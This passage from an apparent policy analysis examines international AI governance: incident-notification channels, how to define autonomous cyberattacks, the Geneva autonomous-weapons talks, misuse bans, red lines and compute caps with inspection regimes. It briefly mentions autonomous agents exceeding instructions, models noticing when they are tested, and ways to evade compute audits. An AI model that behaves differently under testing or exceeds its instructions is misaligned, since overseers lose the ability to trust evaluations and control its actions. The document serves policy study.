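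If a company voluntarily tells Washington that its model has entered a Chinese power company's network, a prompt notice to Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, so "pointless" is too strong. But Al-Sayed is right that a government cannot pass on what it does not know. The 1986 convention works for private reactors because national regulators can require their operators to report an accident.

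American law does not yet provide for this. Under California's 15-day deadline, an alert could reach Beijing more than two weeks after the event, even if the state and then Washington passed the news on within a day. Companies would probably not have to report many break-ins, such as the copying of the fisheries files. Governments that agree to notify each other therefore need domestic reporting laws that cover more incidents and set shorter deadlines. Arvia could require its companies to tell the government within 12 hours whenever a model enters a foreign system without permission.

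### False reassurance

A government could also use the channel to lie. Arvia's intelligence service might break into the computer systems at Belmora's port and then report that a company's AI agent had got in on its own. Belmora might then fail to look for spies. Silence can also mislead if officials start to assume that no message means no incident.

A government can lie on any form, but a form can make lying riskier by requiring details that the other government can check. Arvia's notice could include the time of entry, the account the agent used and the addresses of the computers it came from. Belmora could compare these with its own records. If they did not match, it would have more reason for suspicion than if Arvia had said nothing. Belmora should check every notice, and keep watching its networks whether or not one arrives.

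### Giving away secrets

A report about a model's mistake also reveals something about what the model can do. In Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former American officials recommend talks on AI safety partly because the talks offer Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument is also available to Chinese officials and gives them a reason to disclose as little as possible.

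Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests that the two countries start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. That may be enough for a first notice. Arvia can tell Belmora which server the agent entered, when, and whether the company has stopped it, without describing how the company trained the agent or what else the agent can do. Belmora will also want to know which password failed, and Arvia loses little by sharing this because it reveals a weakness in Belmora's security rather than its own.

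The exchange is harder if the agent used a flaw in software that both countries run. Belmora needs to know about the flaw to repair its systems, but Arvia's spies may want to exploit it elsewhere. A rule that required full technical details in the first notice would give Arvia a reason to send no notice. The two governments could instead require the basic facts immediately and negotiate the rest case by case, though this might leave Belmora exposed for longer.

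### Punishment for reporting

Governments may also stay silent because others have suffered for being honest. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported a new variant of the coronavirus, later named Omicron. Within days, many countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. If a government reported a runaway AI agent, other countries might ban its companies' products.

Arvia and Belmora could agree that a notice is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the European Commission has done for companies. Belmora is unlikely to promise never to respond, because it might later discover that Arvia had ordered the intrusion. It could more easily keep a narrower promise not to use the notice itself as evidence that Arvia was responsible, while remaining free to use anything its own investigators found.

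### Countries outside the channel

The American–Chinese channel also leaves out every other country. It would not have required anyone to warn Australia about the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI reported to the government late. Under the 1986 convention, by contrast, the warning goes to any country the accident may affect.

A worldwide duty to notify other governments of AI incidents looks unlikely soon. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A duty to notify is much lighter than regulation, since it need not restrict what companies build, but his government might not accept the distinction. Two governments with a working form could still let others adopt it one at a time, as NATO members did with the agreements on incidents at sea.

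## What would make an attack autonomous?

People take part in almost every attack that uses AI, because someone has to build the system, give it a goal or switch it on. To ban autonomous attacks, negotiators therefore have to agree on which decisions a person must make before an attack stops being autonomous. This threshold has proved as contentious as the level of damage that makes an attack a use of force. Warning another government about an AI incident is easier, because it doesn't require working out how much of the incident a machine caused alone.

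### Five decisions in one attack

Suppose Belmora is moving troops by rail towards its border with Arvia, and Arvia's cyber unit wants to delay the trains. The operation involves at least five decisions: which target to attack, which method to use, when to launch, whether to continue as conditions change, and when to stop. The table shows three ways to divide them between officers and an AI model. In the last row, Arvia instead runs a defensive system that strikes back at intruders.

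| Version | Target | Method | Launch | Continuing | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | An officer picks the signalling computers | An officer, using code that a model wrote | Officer | Officer | Officer |
| Approved attack | An officer picks the signalling computers | Model | Officer | Model | An officer can stop it |
| Open-ended order | The model, after an officer tells it to delay the trains | Model | Officer | Model | An officer can stop it |
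| Automatic counterattack | The model, which picks any computer it believes is attacking Arvia | Model | Model | Model | An officer can stop it, if there is time |

A ban on attacks that no person launched would cover only the automatic counterattack. A ban on attacks in which a machine chose the target would also cover the open-ended order. A ban on attacks in which a machine made any of the five decisions would also cover the approved attack and a good deal of older software, such as Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's centrifuges. Stuxnet ran in a plant cut off from the internet, so its developers had to program it in advance to recognise the right machines and act without further orders.

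Even a single decision, such as the choice of target, can be more or less specific. Arvia's officer could name one signalling computer, the whole railway company, or anything that helps Belmora move troops, and could truthfully claim in each case to have chosen the target. Circumstances can also change after the officer approves the launch. If Belmora fills one of the trains with evacuees on the third day of the operation, the officer has not approved an attack on them.

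A person can also approve an attack without really making the decision. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, American forces picked out almost 1,000 targets with the help of a chatbot made by Anthropic. One person checking all of them would have had less than 90 seconds for each. A team could have taken longer, but a quick click would still satisfy a rule that only requires someone to approve a target.

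### The Geneva definition

The most developed attempt to define autonomy comes from UN talks on weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties, restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, separate from the cyber groups. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

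Paragraph 25 describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is. Aurel Sari quotes and examines it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The table quotes the paragraph in order, with a question each part leaves open.

| Wording | Left open |
|---|---|
| "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" | Which sensors and computers belong to the weapon |
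| "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | Whether every component that could help with these tasks counts |
| "in a way that results in loss of life" | Whether a weapon counts if its users expect it to destroy only equipment |
| "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | How much a person must do, and when |

Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon under the older wording. Under the new wording it might be, because the two operate together. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the new wording meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third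 guide the strike, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. States may therefore be unable to tell in advance which equipment makes up the autonomous weapon.

The word "capable" prevents a government from exempting a weapon merely by promising that soldiers will stay in charge of it. *Working Paper #2* (2018) from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts, warned that some weapons might need only a software switch to become fully autonomous. Armies could secretly prepare that option for systems they had declared to be under human control.

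The final wording on human intervention, in paragraph 25, is looser than an earlier version. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft, described a system that identifies, selects and engages a target without a human operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks". A system still qualified if a person had set the target's parameters. Under that draft, a system carrying out Arvia's open-ended order would therefore have counted as autonomous, had the order involved a weapon. Paragraph 25 does not tie the intervention to particular tasks, so Arvia could argue that switching the system on is enough intervention.

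The Geneva text would be of limited use in an agreement on cyberattacks. It covers weapons that kill, and a cyberattack that delays a train or copies a file normally doesn't kill anyone. Drafters could borrow the text's three verbs, but they would have to decide what it means for software to "engage" a target.

### What the group removed

The definition determines only which weapons the rest of the report covers. Le Poidevin reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) that American and Russian opposition made it doubtful, on the last day of the talks, that the group would agree on any rules. Diplomats from the two countries spent nearly 15 hours that day revising the document behind closed doors, according to IANS. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had sent.

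IANS and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describe what the text lost:

- a requirement for people to review military targets identified by AI before an attack;
- requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable;
- explainability and traceability, which help investigators find out how a system reached a decision and who was responsible;
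- ethical considerations;
- references to the design and development of the weapons;
- references to international law as a whole, which the group narrowed to humanitarian law.

The group kept a statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it kept restrictions on systems that cannot comply. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the text also requires an understanding of how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. This is a weaker safeguard than requiring weapons to be predictable if it lets commanders use a weapon they know behaves erratically.

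The deleted review of targets would have tied human control to a particular decision. Without it, governments have more room to decide what control involves. Russia told the same meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that states should choose the forms and methods of control. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, and warned against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The United Kingdom and China welcomed the report.

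### The review conference of November 2026

By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members, but the convention makes decisions by consensus. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

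The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Its members agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, and the talks will continue until 2028. Ziegler described the result as a minimal consensus in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate to Russia, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also blames American opposition.

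Unlike the cyber talks, the CCW talks produced an agreed description of their subject, but the group still could not get a mandate for a treaty on it. Consensus may even have been easier because no prohibition yet depended on the description.

### How much control is "meaningful"?

Many supporters of new rules want people to keep "meaningful human control" over weapons. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, Cook calls this standard useless, and possibly harmful, unless states work out what it means in practice. He proposes judging a weapon by time, geography and discernment. A weapon that searches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes needs less supervision than one that searches a city for a week, especially if the second weapon is bad at telling soldiers from civilians. But governments would still have to decide how long a weapon may search.

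The American government prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from a Pentagon directive. Its 2018 paper, *Human Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says a computer might perform some functions better than a person. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released it by late September.

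A ship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and requiring human approval for each shot could get them killed. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for ICRAC, accept that milder human control may be enough for some defensive systems, so one strict procedure for every weapon would not work. They also reject definitions at the other extreme, criticising a Dutch approach for leaving a weapon free of human restraint after deployment, which is especially dangerous among civilians.

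A flexible standard can work inside one army, where commanders know the weapon and can punish an officer who misuses it, but between rivals it lets each government judge its own conduct. CCW delegates tried another flexible standard, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but in September 2025 they were still debating what it meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

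### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed a much narrower principle, that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It covers one act and can be applied without a general theory of autonomy. It does not cover the software that detects missiles or recommends a response, although a president who has six minutes to decide may depend heavily on that software. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers the principle an important point of agreement, but sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

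In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University separately proposed extending the principle to cyberattacks. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises their proposals.

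Sisson would let only people start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications, or on its strategically important infrastructure. She is concerned that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under an intruder's control, and that the country under attack might be unable to tell an accident from an ordered attack. Her rule would permit Arvia's approved attack on the railway signals, even if the railway counted as strategically important, because an officer launched it.

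Jiang would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He wants protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare, and an incident hotline. He warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity and the other country might mistake the response for an attack, as could happen with Arvia's automatic counterattack. He also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same phrase to justify different amounts of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

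The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen two months later appears broader than the 2024 one, but also vaguer. Describing it in a television interview quoted by AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Bessent first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

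These versions set different thresholds. "Any military decisions" would include a computer's choice of which lorry to repair first, while "major military actions" might exclude a cyberattack on a single port. A rule about launching an operation would let a model continue and widen it afterwards. "Involved" is weaker than "control", the word used in 2024, because an officer who starts the open-ended attack on the railway and goes home has been involved in it but no longer controls it. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

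### Does a small human share count?

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's Claude model to run most of an espionage campaign. People chose the targets and approved a few important steps.

Machines did most of the work in the campaign, but people chose the targets, so whether it was autonomous depends on which of these is the test. The amount of work is a poor basis for a prohibition, because governments would have to agree on what to count. If an officer spends an hour choosing a target while a model sends thousands of requests to the victim's computers, the machine's share depends on whether they count hours or requests. Arvia could also evade a ban on attacks in which machines did more than 90% of the work by having a clerk approve hundreds of trivial steps.

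People can be responsible for an attack even if they do little of the work. A general who orders an artillery strike does almost none of the physical work, but the strike is still the general's decision. If the people who chose the targets of the 2025 campaign were acting for a state, the operation was legally that state's act, however little they did themselves.

A few approvals may not keep an operation under control. If a model is working through many networks at once, the people in charge may not notice that it has entered a hospital's network until it requests permission to copy the records. A ban meant to prevent accidents should therefore cover some attacks that people started deliberately. The drafters would have to decide which later steps need fresh approval, such as entering a new organisation's network or deleting data, and could then ignore the percentages.

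### Three ways to write the rule

Negotiators could require a degree of human control, require a person to authorise named acts, or ban attacks on named targets whether or not a machine makes the decisions. For each option, the table shows what an outsider, such as the victim's investigators or an inspector from a third country, could establish after an attack.

| | Degree of human control | Human authorisation for named acts | Ban on named targets |
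|---|---|---|---|
| Example | States keep meaningful human control over cyberattacks | Only a person may launch a cyberattack on a power grid | No state may attack another's nuclear command systems by cyber means |
| What governments must agree on | How much control is enough | Which acts need approval, and how specific it must be | Which systems the ban protects, and what counts as an attack |
| Does human approval make the act permissible under the rule? | Only if the control is sufficient | Yes | No |
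| Main evidence | The system's design and what its operators knew and did | An order given before the act | Traces and damage on the victim's computers |
| Who holds the evidence | The attacker | The attacker | The victim |
| Could an outsider check? | Rarely | Only with the attacker's records | Usually what happened, but not always who did it |

A threshold based on the degree of human control is the hardest to check. If Belmora's signalling fails, its engineers can study the commands that reached their computers. Commands that arrive faster than anyone could type suggest automation, but human hackers also run automated scripts. The engineers cannot see whether an officer in Arvia was watching, understood what the model was doing or had time to stop it. Records of explainable and traceable decisions would help an inspector who had access to them, so the deletions in Geneva matter.

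An authorisation rule gives the inspector something more definite to look for, an order with a name and a time on it. When an officer signs the order, Arvia could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would later show that nobody had changed them. The code would not show that the officer had thought about the decision, and a secret service is unlikely to publish even that. To prove that it had followed the rule, Arvia would also have to admit that it had ordered the attack. The rule is still useful, because Arvia could no longer excuse an attack on a named target by saying that its military AI had acted alone, since it would then be admitting a breach.

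A ban on named targets is the easiest for Belmora to check, since it knows which of its own systems failed and can show the traces to others. It would still have to attribute the attack, but it would not have to work out how Arvia's officers and software had divided the work. India and Pakistan agreed on a comparable rule in 1988, when they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992.

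A list of computers would be harder to exchange than a list of reactors. Belmora might not want to tell Arvia which servers carry its nuclear orders. Some of those servers may also carry conventional military messages, so Arvia might want to keep the option of attacking them in a war. Drafters would also have to decide whether a spy who enters a server and changes nothing has attacked it.

A rule can also set target restrictions that apply only to autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example of a riskier target is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary use before the strike. The proposal would protect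 civilians better than a general promise of human control, but an investigator who finds a destroyed bus would still have to find out whether a soldier or a machine had selected it.

Jiang's red line on nuclear command has the same difficulty, because it forbids only attacks that AI carries out autonomously. Removing that condition would make a breach easier to prove, but both governments would have to give up an option they may want in a war. They have a strong reason to do so for the few systems whose failure could be mistaken for the start of a nuclear attack. An authorisation rule is more realistic for railways, ports and other targets that armed forces are unlikely to renounce, though enforcing it would depend on records that the attacker keeps.

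## What counts as misuse of a model, and is a limit on capability easier to agree?

Negotiators can write rules for the people who use AI and the companies that build it, which avoids the question of how much a machine decided. Model misuse is the use of an AI model by a person, group or state for a forbidden purpose, so a ban has to specify which purposes are forbidden. The main alternative is to limit the systems themselves, either by what they can do or by how much computing power goes into training them. A government could check compliance with such a limit before anyone was hurt.

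### Criminals, states and careless companies

If a criminal uses an Arvian company's model to shut down clinics in Belmora, the law already covers most of the case, because the UN cybercrime convention treats breaking into a computer as an offence whatever tool the intruder uses. A separate ban on misuse would matter mainly for what happens before the break-in, such as asking a model for a plan of attack or selling access to a model without its safeguards. The ban's drafters would have to decide whether the offence begins when the person asks, when the model answers, or when somebody tries the plan. They would also need to require intent, or a novelist who asked how a character might close a clinic could be committing a crime.

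If Arvia's soldiers used a model to close the clinics, a ban would have to define who counts as the state. An attacker's link to the state could be hard to prove if, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, the public evidence came from the company whose model the attackers used. The ban would also have to define which operations it forbids. Governments that disagree about whether a soldier may secretly copy a ministry's files will still disagree when the soldier uses a model. A ban limited to operations that use AI would also let Arvia close the same clinics by having people type the commands.

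Negligence is different because nobody at the company wants the clinics to close. The ban must define how much care is required, and from whom. Suppose the developer releases a model with weak safeguards even though its own tests showed that the model was good at breaking into medical networks. Belmora then warns the host, the firm whose computers run the model, that a customer is attacking Belmora's clinics, and the host leaves the account open for a week. A rule that companies must "prevent misuse" is too vague for either firm to know what it has to do. The host's duty would be clearer under a rule that hosts must suspend an account within 24 hours of a credible warning, though the drafters would still need to define "credible". An agreement between states would also have to oblige Arvia to enforce these rules, which would turn part of the disputed duty of due diligence into a specific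 promise.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats intent and the entity involved as two separate dimensions of a risk. Drafters have a practical reason to do the same, because a victim usually learns what happened before learning who was responsible.

### The same request for defence and attack

Security researchers look for flaws in software so its owners can fix them. To prove a flaw is real, they often write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Attackers need the same flaw and the same program, which makes this work dual-use.

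Suppose five people each ask a model to find a flaw in the software of Belmora's hospital drug pumps and write an exploit for it.

| Who asks | Purpose | Who gave permission | Is it misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's security staff | Repair the pumps | The hospital | No |
| A firm the hospital has hired to test six spare pumps for two weeks | Repair the pumps | The hospital, within those limits | No, unless the firm tests other pumps or continues into a third week |
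| A researcher who bought a second-hand pump | Warn the manufacturer | Nobody, but the researcher owns the pump | Disputed |
| A criminal gang | Demand a ransom | Nobody | Yes |
| Arvia's intelligence service | Keep the exploit for a future conflict | Arvia's government | Only if the ban covers preparation |

The hospital and the gang can make identical requests, so a list of forbidden requests would either block the hospital or allow the gang. Authorisation is easier to check than purpose because a contract names the systems and the dates. But the drafters must specify whose permission counts. Arvia's spies have their own government's permission, so an agreement between states would have to require permission from the owner of the system under attack. If it also required the manufacturer's permission, the manufacturer could refuse and so prevent the researcher from warning anyone about its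 pump.

A company that receives one of these requests sees only what the customer types. It can ask for identification and a copy of the contract, and it can reserve its most capable models for customers it has vetted. An attacker can forge the contract, divide the task into pieces that look harmless, or download a model and run it where no company sees the requests. The internet security specialist Eric Rescorla (2026) concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical. A ban that made companies responsible for every successful attack would therefore set a standard they could not meet. Governments could more reasonably require specific precautions, but companies would have to take most of these before releasing a downloadable model.

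### The campaign for red lines

Some campaigners want an international agreement that forbids certain uses or behaviours of AI outright, which they call red lines. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to reach one by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and the former OPCW head Ahmet Üzümcü. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached such an agreement.

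The organisers distinguish between how people use AI and how AI systems behave. Their examples of forbidden uses include giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons and running a chatbot that makes people believe it is human. Under behaviours, they would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. That example depends on both the agent's capability and somebody releasing it, so the two groups overlap.

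The campaign does not endorse any specific red line and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats, which probably made it easier to sign. The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because even rivals have a common interest in avoiding disasters. The cyber talks suggest that a common interest may not be enough, since governments also shared one in keeping hospitals open and still could not agree on what counted as an attack.

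Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, list the six domains on which the campaign's workshops converged:

- mass manipulation;
- children's safety;
- loss of control over AI systems;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- lethal autonomous weapons.

The Athens Roundtable, a similar meeting, brought more than 140 people from government, industry and other fields to London in December 2025, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026). Its participants combined manipulation and children's safety, and added AI control of critical infrastructure and a domain for human rights and justice. The lists cover mostly the same subjects, but naming a subject does not define which acts are prohibited.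 "Offensive cyber capabilities" could cover a model that writes a convincing scam email or only one that can shut down a power grid.

A model's behaviour can be as hard to judge as its use. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists breaking into computer systems as an example of a red line for AI. The firm that tests the hospital's pumps might use a model to do that, so drafters would have to add "without permission" and decide whose permission counts.

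The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, proposes that developers be required to show that their systems will not cross a red line, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. Belmora would then not have to wait for an attack or identify a culprit, but it would need to agree with Arvia on what the developer's tests must measure.

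### What twenty jurisdictions forbid

Schwab and colleagues asked whether national rules could provide the wording for international red lines. They examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. All 20 are AI middle powers, which the researchers define as jurisdictions without a company that builds the most capable models.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the full text of laws, official guidance, strategies and bills, and did not accept summaries or news reports as sources. They counted only provisions aimed at general-purpose AI or its particular risks, and recorded when a jurisdiction had no rule. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

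The researchers found 127 prohibitions and sorted them by what they target.

| Target | Number | How Belmora might write one | How Belmora would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use | 90 | Nobody may use AI to attack a hospital | Investigate what people do |
| A capability | 24 | Nobody may release a model that can break into hospital networks by itself | Test the model before release |
| An outcome | 13 | No AI system may cause a hospital to close | Require incident reports and hold someone liable |

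Most of the international debate is about capabilities, but bans on uses outnumber bans on capabilities by nearly four to one. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. None of the 127 bans defines a level of capability at which it takes effect.

The existing capability rules also differ too much to combine easily. On loss of control, no two of the following rules have the same threshold. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. An assessment framework in New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and a way to shut a system down. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice obliges signatories not to proceed in some circumstances.

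The uses of AI that could do the most harm are covered by the fewest prohibitions. Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition on help with weapons of mass destruction and none on offensive cyber capabilities. Ordinary laws against hacking still apply to people who use AI, but the researchers counted only laws that mention AI. They also left out military and national security rules, which may contain other limits.

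Few of the prohibitions come with a way to discover violations. Of the 127, 56% do not specify who would notice a breach. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 specify no method of detection. Many of those 27 are in criminal laws and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, the police or bad publicity.

The choice of countries explains part of the result. A government without a leading developer has little influence over what a model can do at release, so it regulates the people who use the model at home. The study does not cover the United States or China, which have more influence over capabilities. One author works for The Future Society, which helps lead the red-lines campaign, but the finding does little to help the campaign. Negotiators who want to copy national law will find plenty on uses but almost no tested wording on dangerous capabilities.

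### "Meaningful uplift"

AI companies have written more about capabilities than governments have. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 developers made safety commitments, and companies have since published frameworks that set capability thresholds for their own models. A company names a dangerous capability and tests its models for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company takes a precaution, such as delaying the release or protecting the model better against theft.

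After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that these thresholds are largely qualitative or based on capabilities alone. Their example is "meaningful uplift" for someone trying to make a biological weapon. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. They write that the phrase identifies the danger correctly but is not quantitative enough to enforce consistently.

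In an invented test, a company asks 100 volunteers to break into a practice network. Five of the 50 who work without a model succeed, as do nine of the 50 who have one. The company can describe the rise from 10% to 18% as eight percentage points, and a critic can describe it as an 80% increase. With so few volunteers, the difference could also be chance, and the result would probably change if the volunteers were professional hackers. A company can decide for itself which measure to use, how many volunteers to test and how skilled they should be, but Arvia and Belmora would have to agree on these choices before either could accuse the other of permitting a forbidden model.

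Jackson and colleagues also object that a test of capability does not measure risk, because the danger depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves. They discuss methods that estimate the harm directly. One multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. If 20 gangs each attack five Belmoran hospitals a year, 4% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage, the expected damage is $8 million a year.

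Arvia and Belmora agree to forbid any model that would add more than $10 million a year in damage. Belmora's experts predict that a new model would bring in ten more gangs, raise the number of attacks per gang to eight and increase the success rate to 6%. Damage would then rise by $20.8 million to $28.8 million, so the model would be forbidden. Arvia's experts accept the 6% but expect no additional gangs or attacks. They estimate that damage would rise by only $4 million to $12 million, so the model would be legal. The governments agree on an exact threshold but disagree about whether the model would exceed it, because their experts predict different numbers of gangs and attacks.

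Better data would narrow the gap, but Jackson and colleagues expect data on what attackers could do without AI to become scarcer as attackers adopt it for routine work. That will make it harder to calculate how much a new model adds. Workshop participants also worried that companies could game the tests and that models might notice when someone is testing them.

### A cap on computing power

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose counting computing operations, which would avoid most of these judgements. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition open to all states.

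The limits use two units: the number of operations in a training run and the computing capacity of an H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | More than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training below those limits | More than 10^22 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
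| Small training runs | Up to 10^22 operations | Free |
| Owning AI chips | A cluster equal to more than 16 H100s | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

These limits are strict. The EU presumes systemic risk at ten times the training compute that the draft treaty bans, and California's law on frontier models applies from a hundred times that amount. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would have banned a model that was already in public use when Scher and colleagues wrote it.

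The draft defines superintelligence as an AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation has "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Belmora would only have to prove how much computing an Arvian company had done, not what the company intended or what its model could do.

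Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they chose computing power because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before a company trains it. A cap on operations is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for harm. A small model trained mainly on exploits might be very good at attacking hospitals and stay under the cap, while a large model for medical research might exceed it. The draft treaty allows exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and other activities that its technical body considers safe, so officials would still have to judge some systems by their purpose.

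The cap would also do little about the misuse of models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them. The draft limits further training but does not try to stop people from using these models.

### How inspectors would check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how governments could enforce a limit of this kind. Inspectors would first visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They would then use compute accounting, which resembles a financial audit. The operator declares what its chips did, inspectors check a sample by rerunning some of the work, and the operator shows that the remaining chip time was too short for a forbidden training run.

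Suppose an Arvian data centre has 1,000 H100s. In a 30-day month they provide 720,000 chip-hours, and inspectors confirm what the chips did for 700,000 of them, or 97%. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 10^22 operations take about 2,800 chip-hours and 10^24 take about 280,000. The missing 20,000 hours are too few for a banned run, but they are enough for a run of about 7 × 10^22 operations, which requires approval, so the audit could miss a violation. If the same number went missing every month and the company could combine those hours in one project, it would reach the banned level after 14 months.

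Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would add independent checks so that a cheat had to defeat several at once. They describe six layers:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
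- the work of national intelligence agencies.

The last three could start with little preparation, though their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were. States could probably evade the first three until engineers solve several technical problems. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect most of their methods to need years of research, but think that letting inspectors into buildings can often replace missing technology.

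The rules would be hardest to enforce at small sites. The draft treaty regulates any cluster above 16 chips, but Baker and colleagues studied projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A company might also spread a training run across many small sites.

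Governments would have to open some of their most secret projects to a rival. Under the draft, anyone planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations must show the code and data to the treaty's technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. Even an exact limit can lead to disputes about measurement, as the United States and the Soviet Union found with their 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. But disputes about missing chip-hours at least concern something inspectors can count.

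### How quickly a cap goes out of date

A fixed cap on training compute becomes weaker as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes *C* operations to reach today would take *C*/3^*t* after *t* years.

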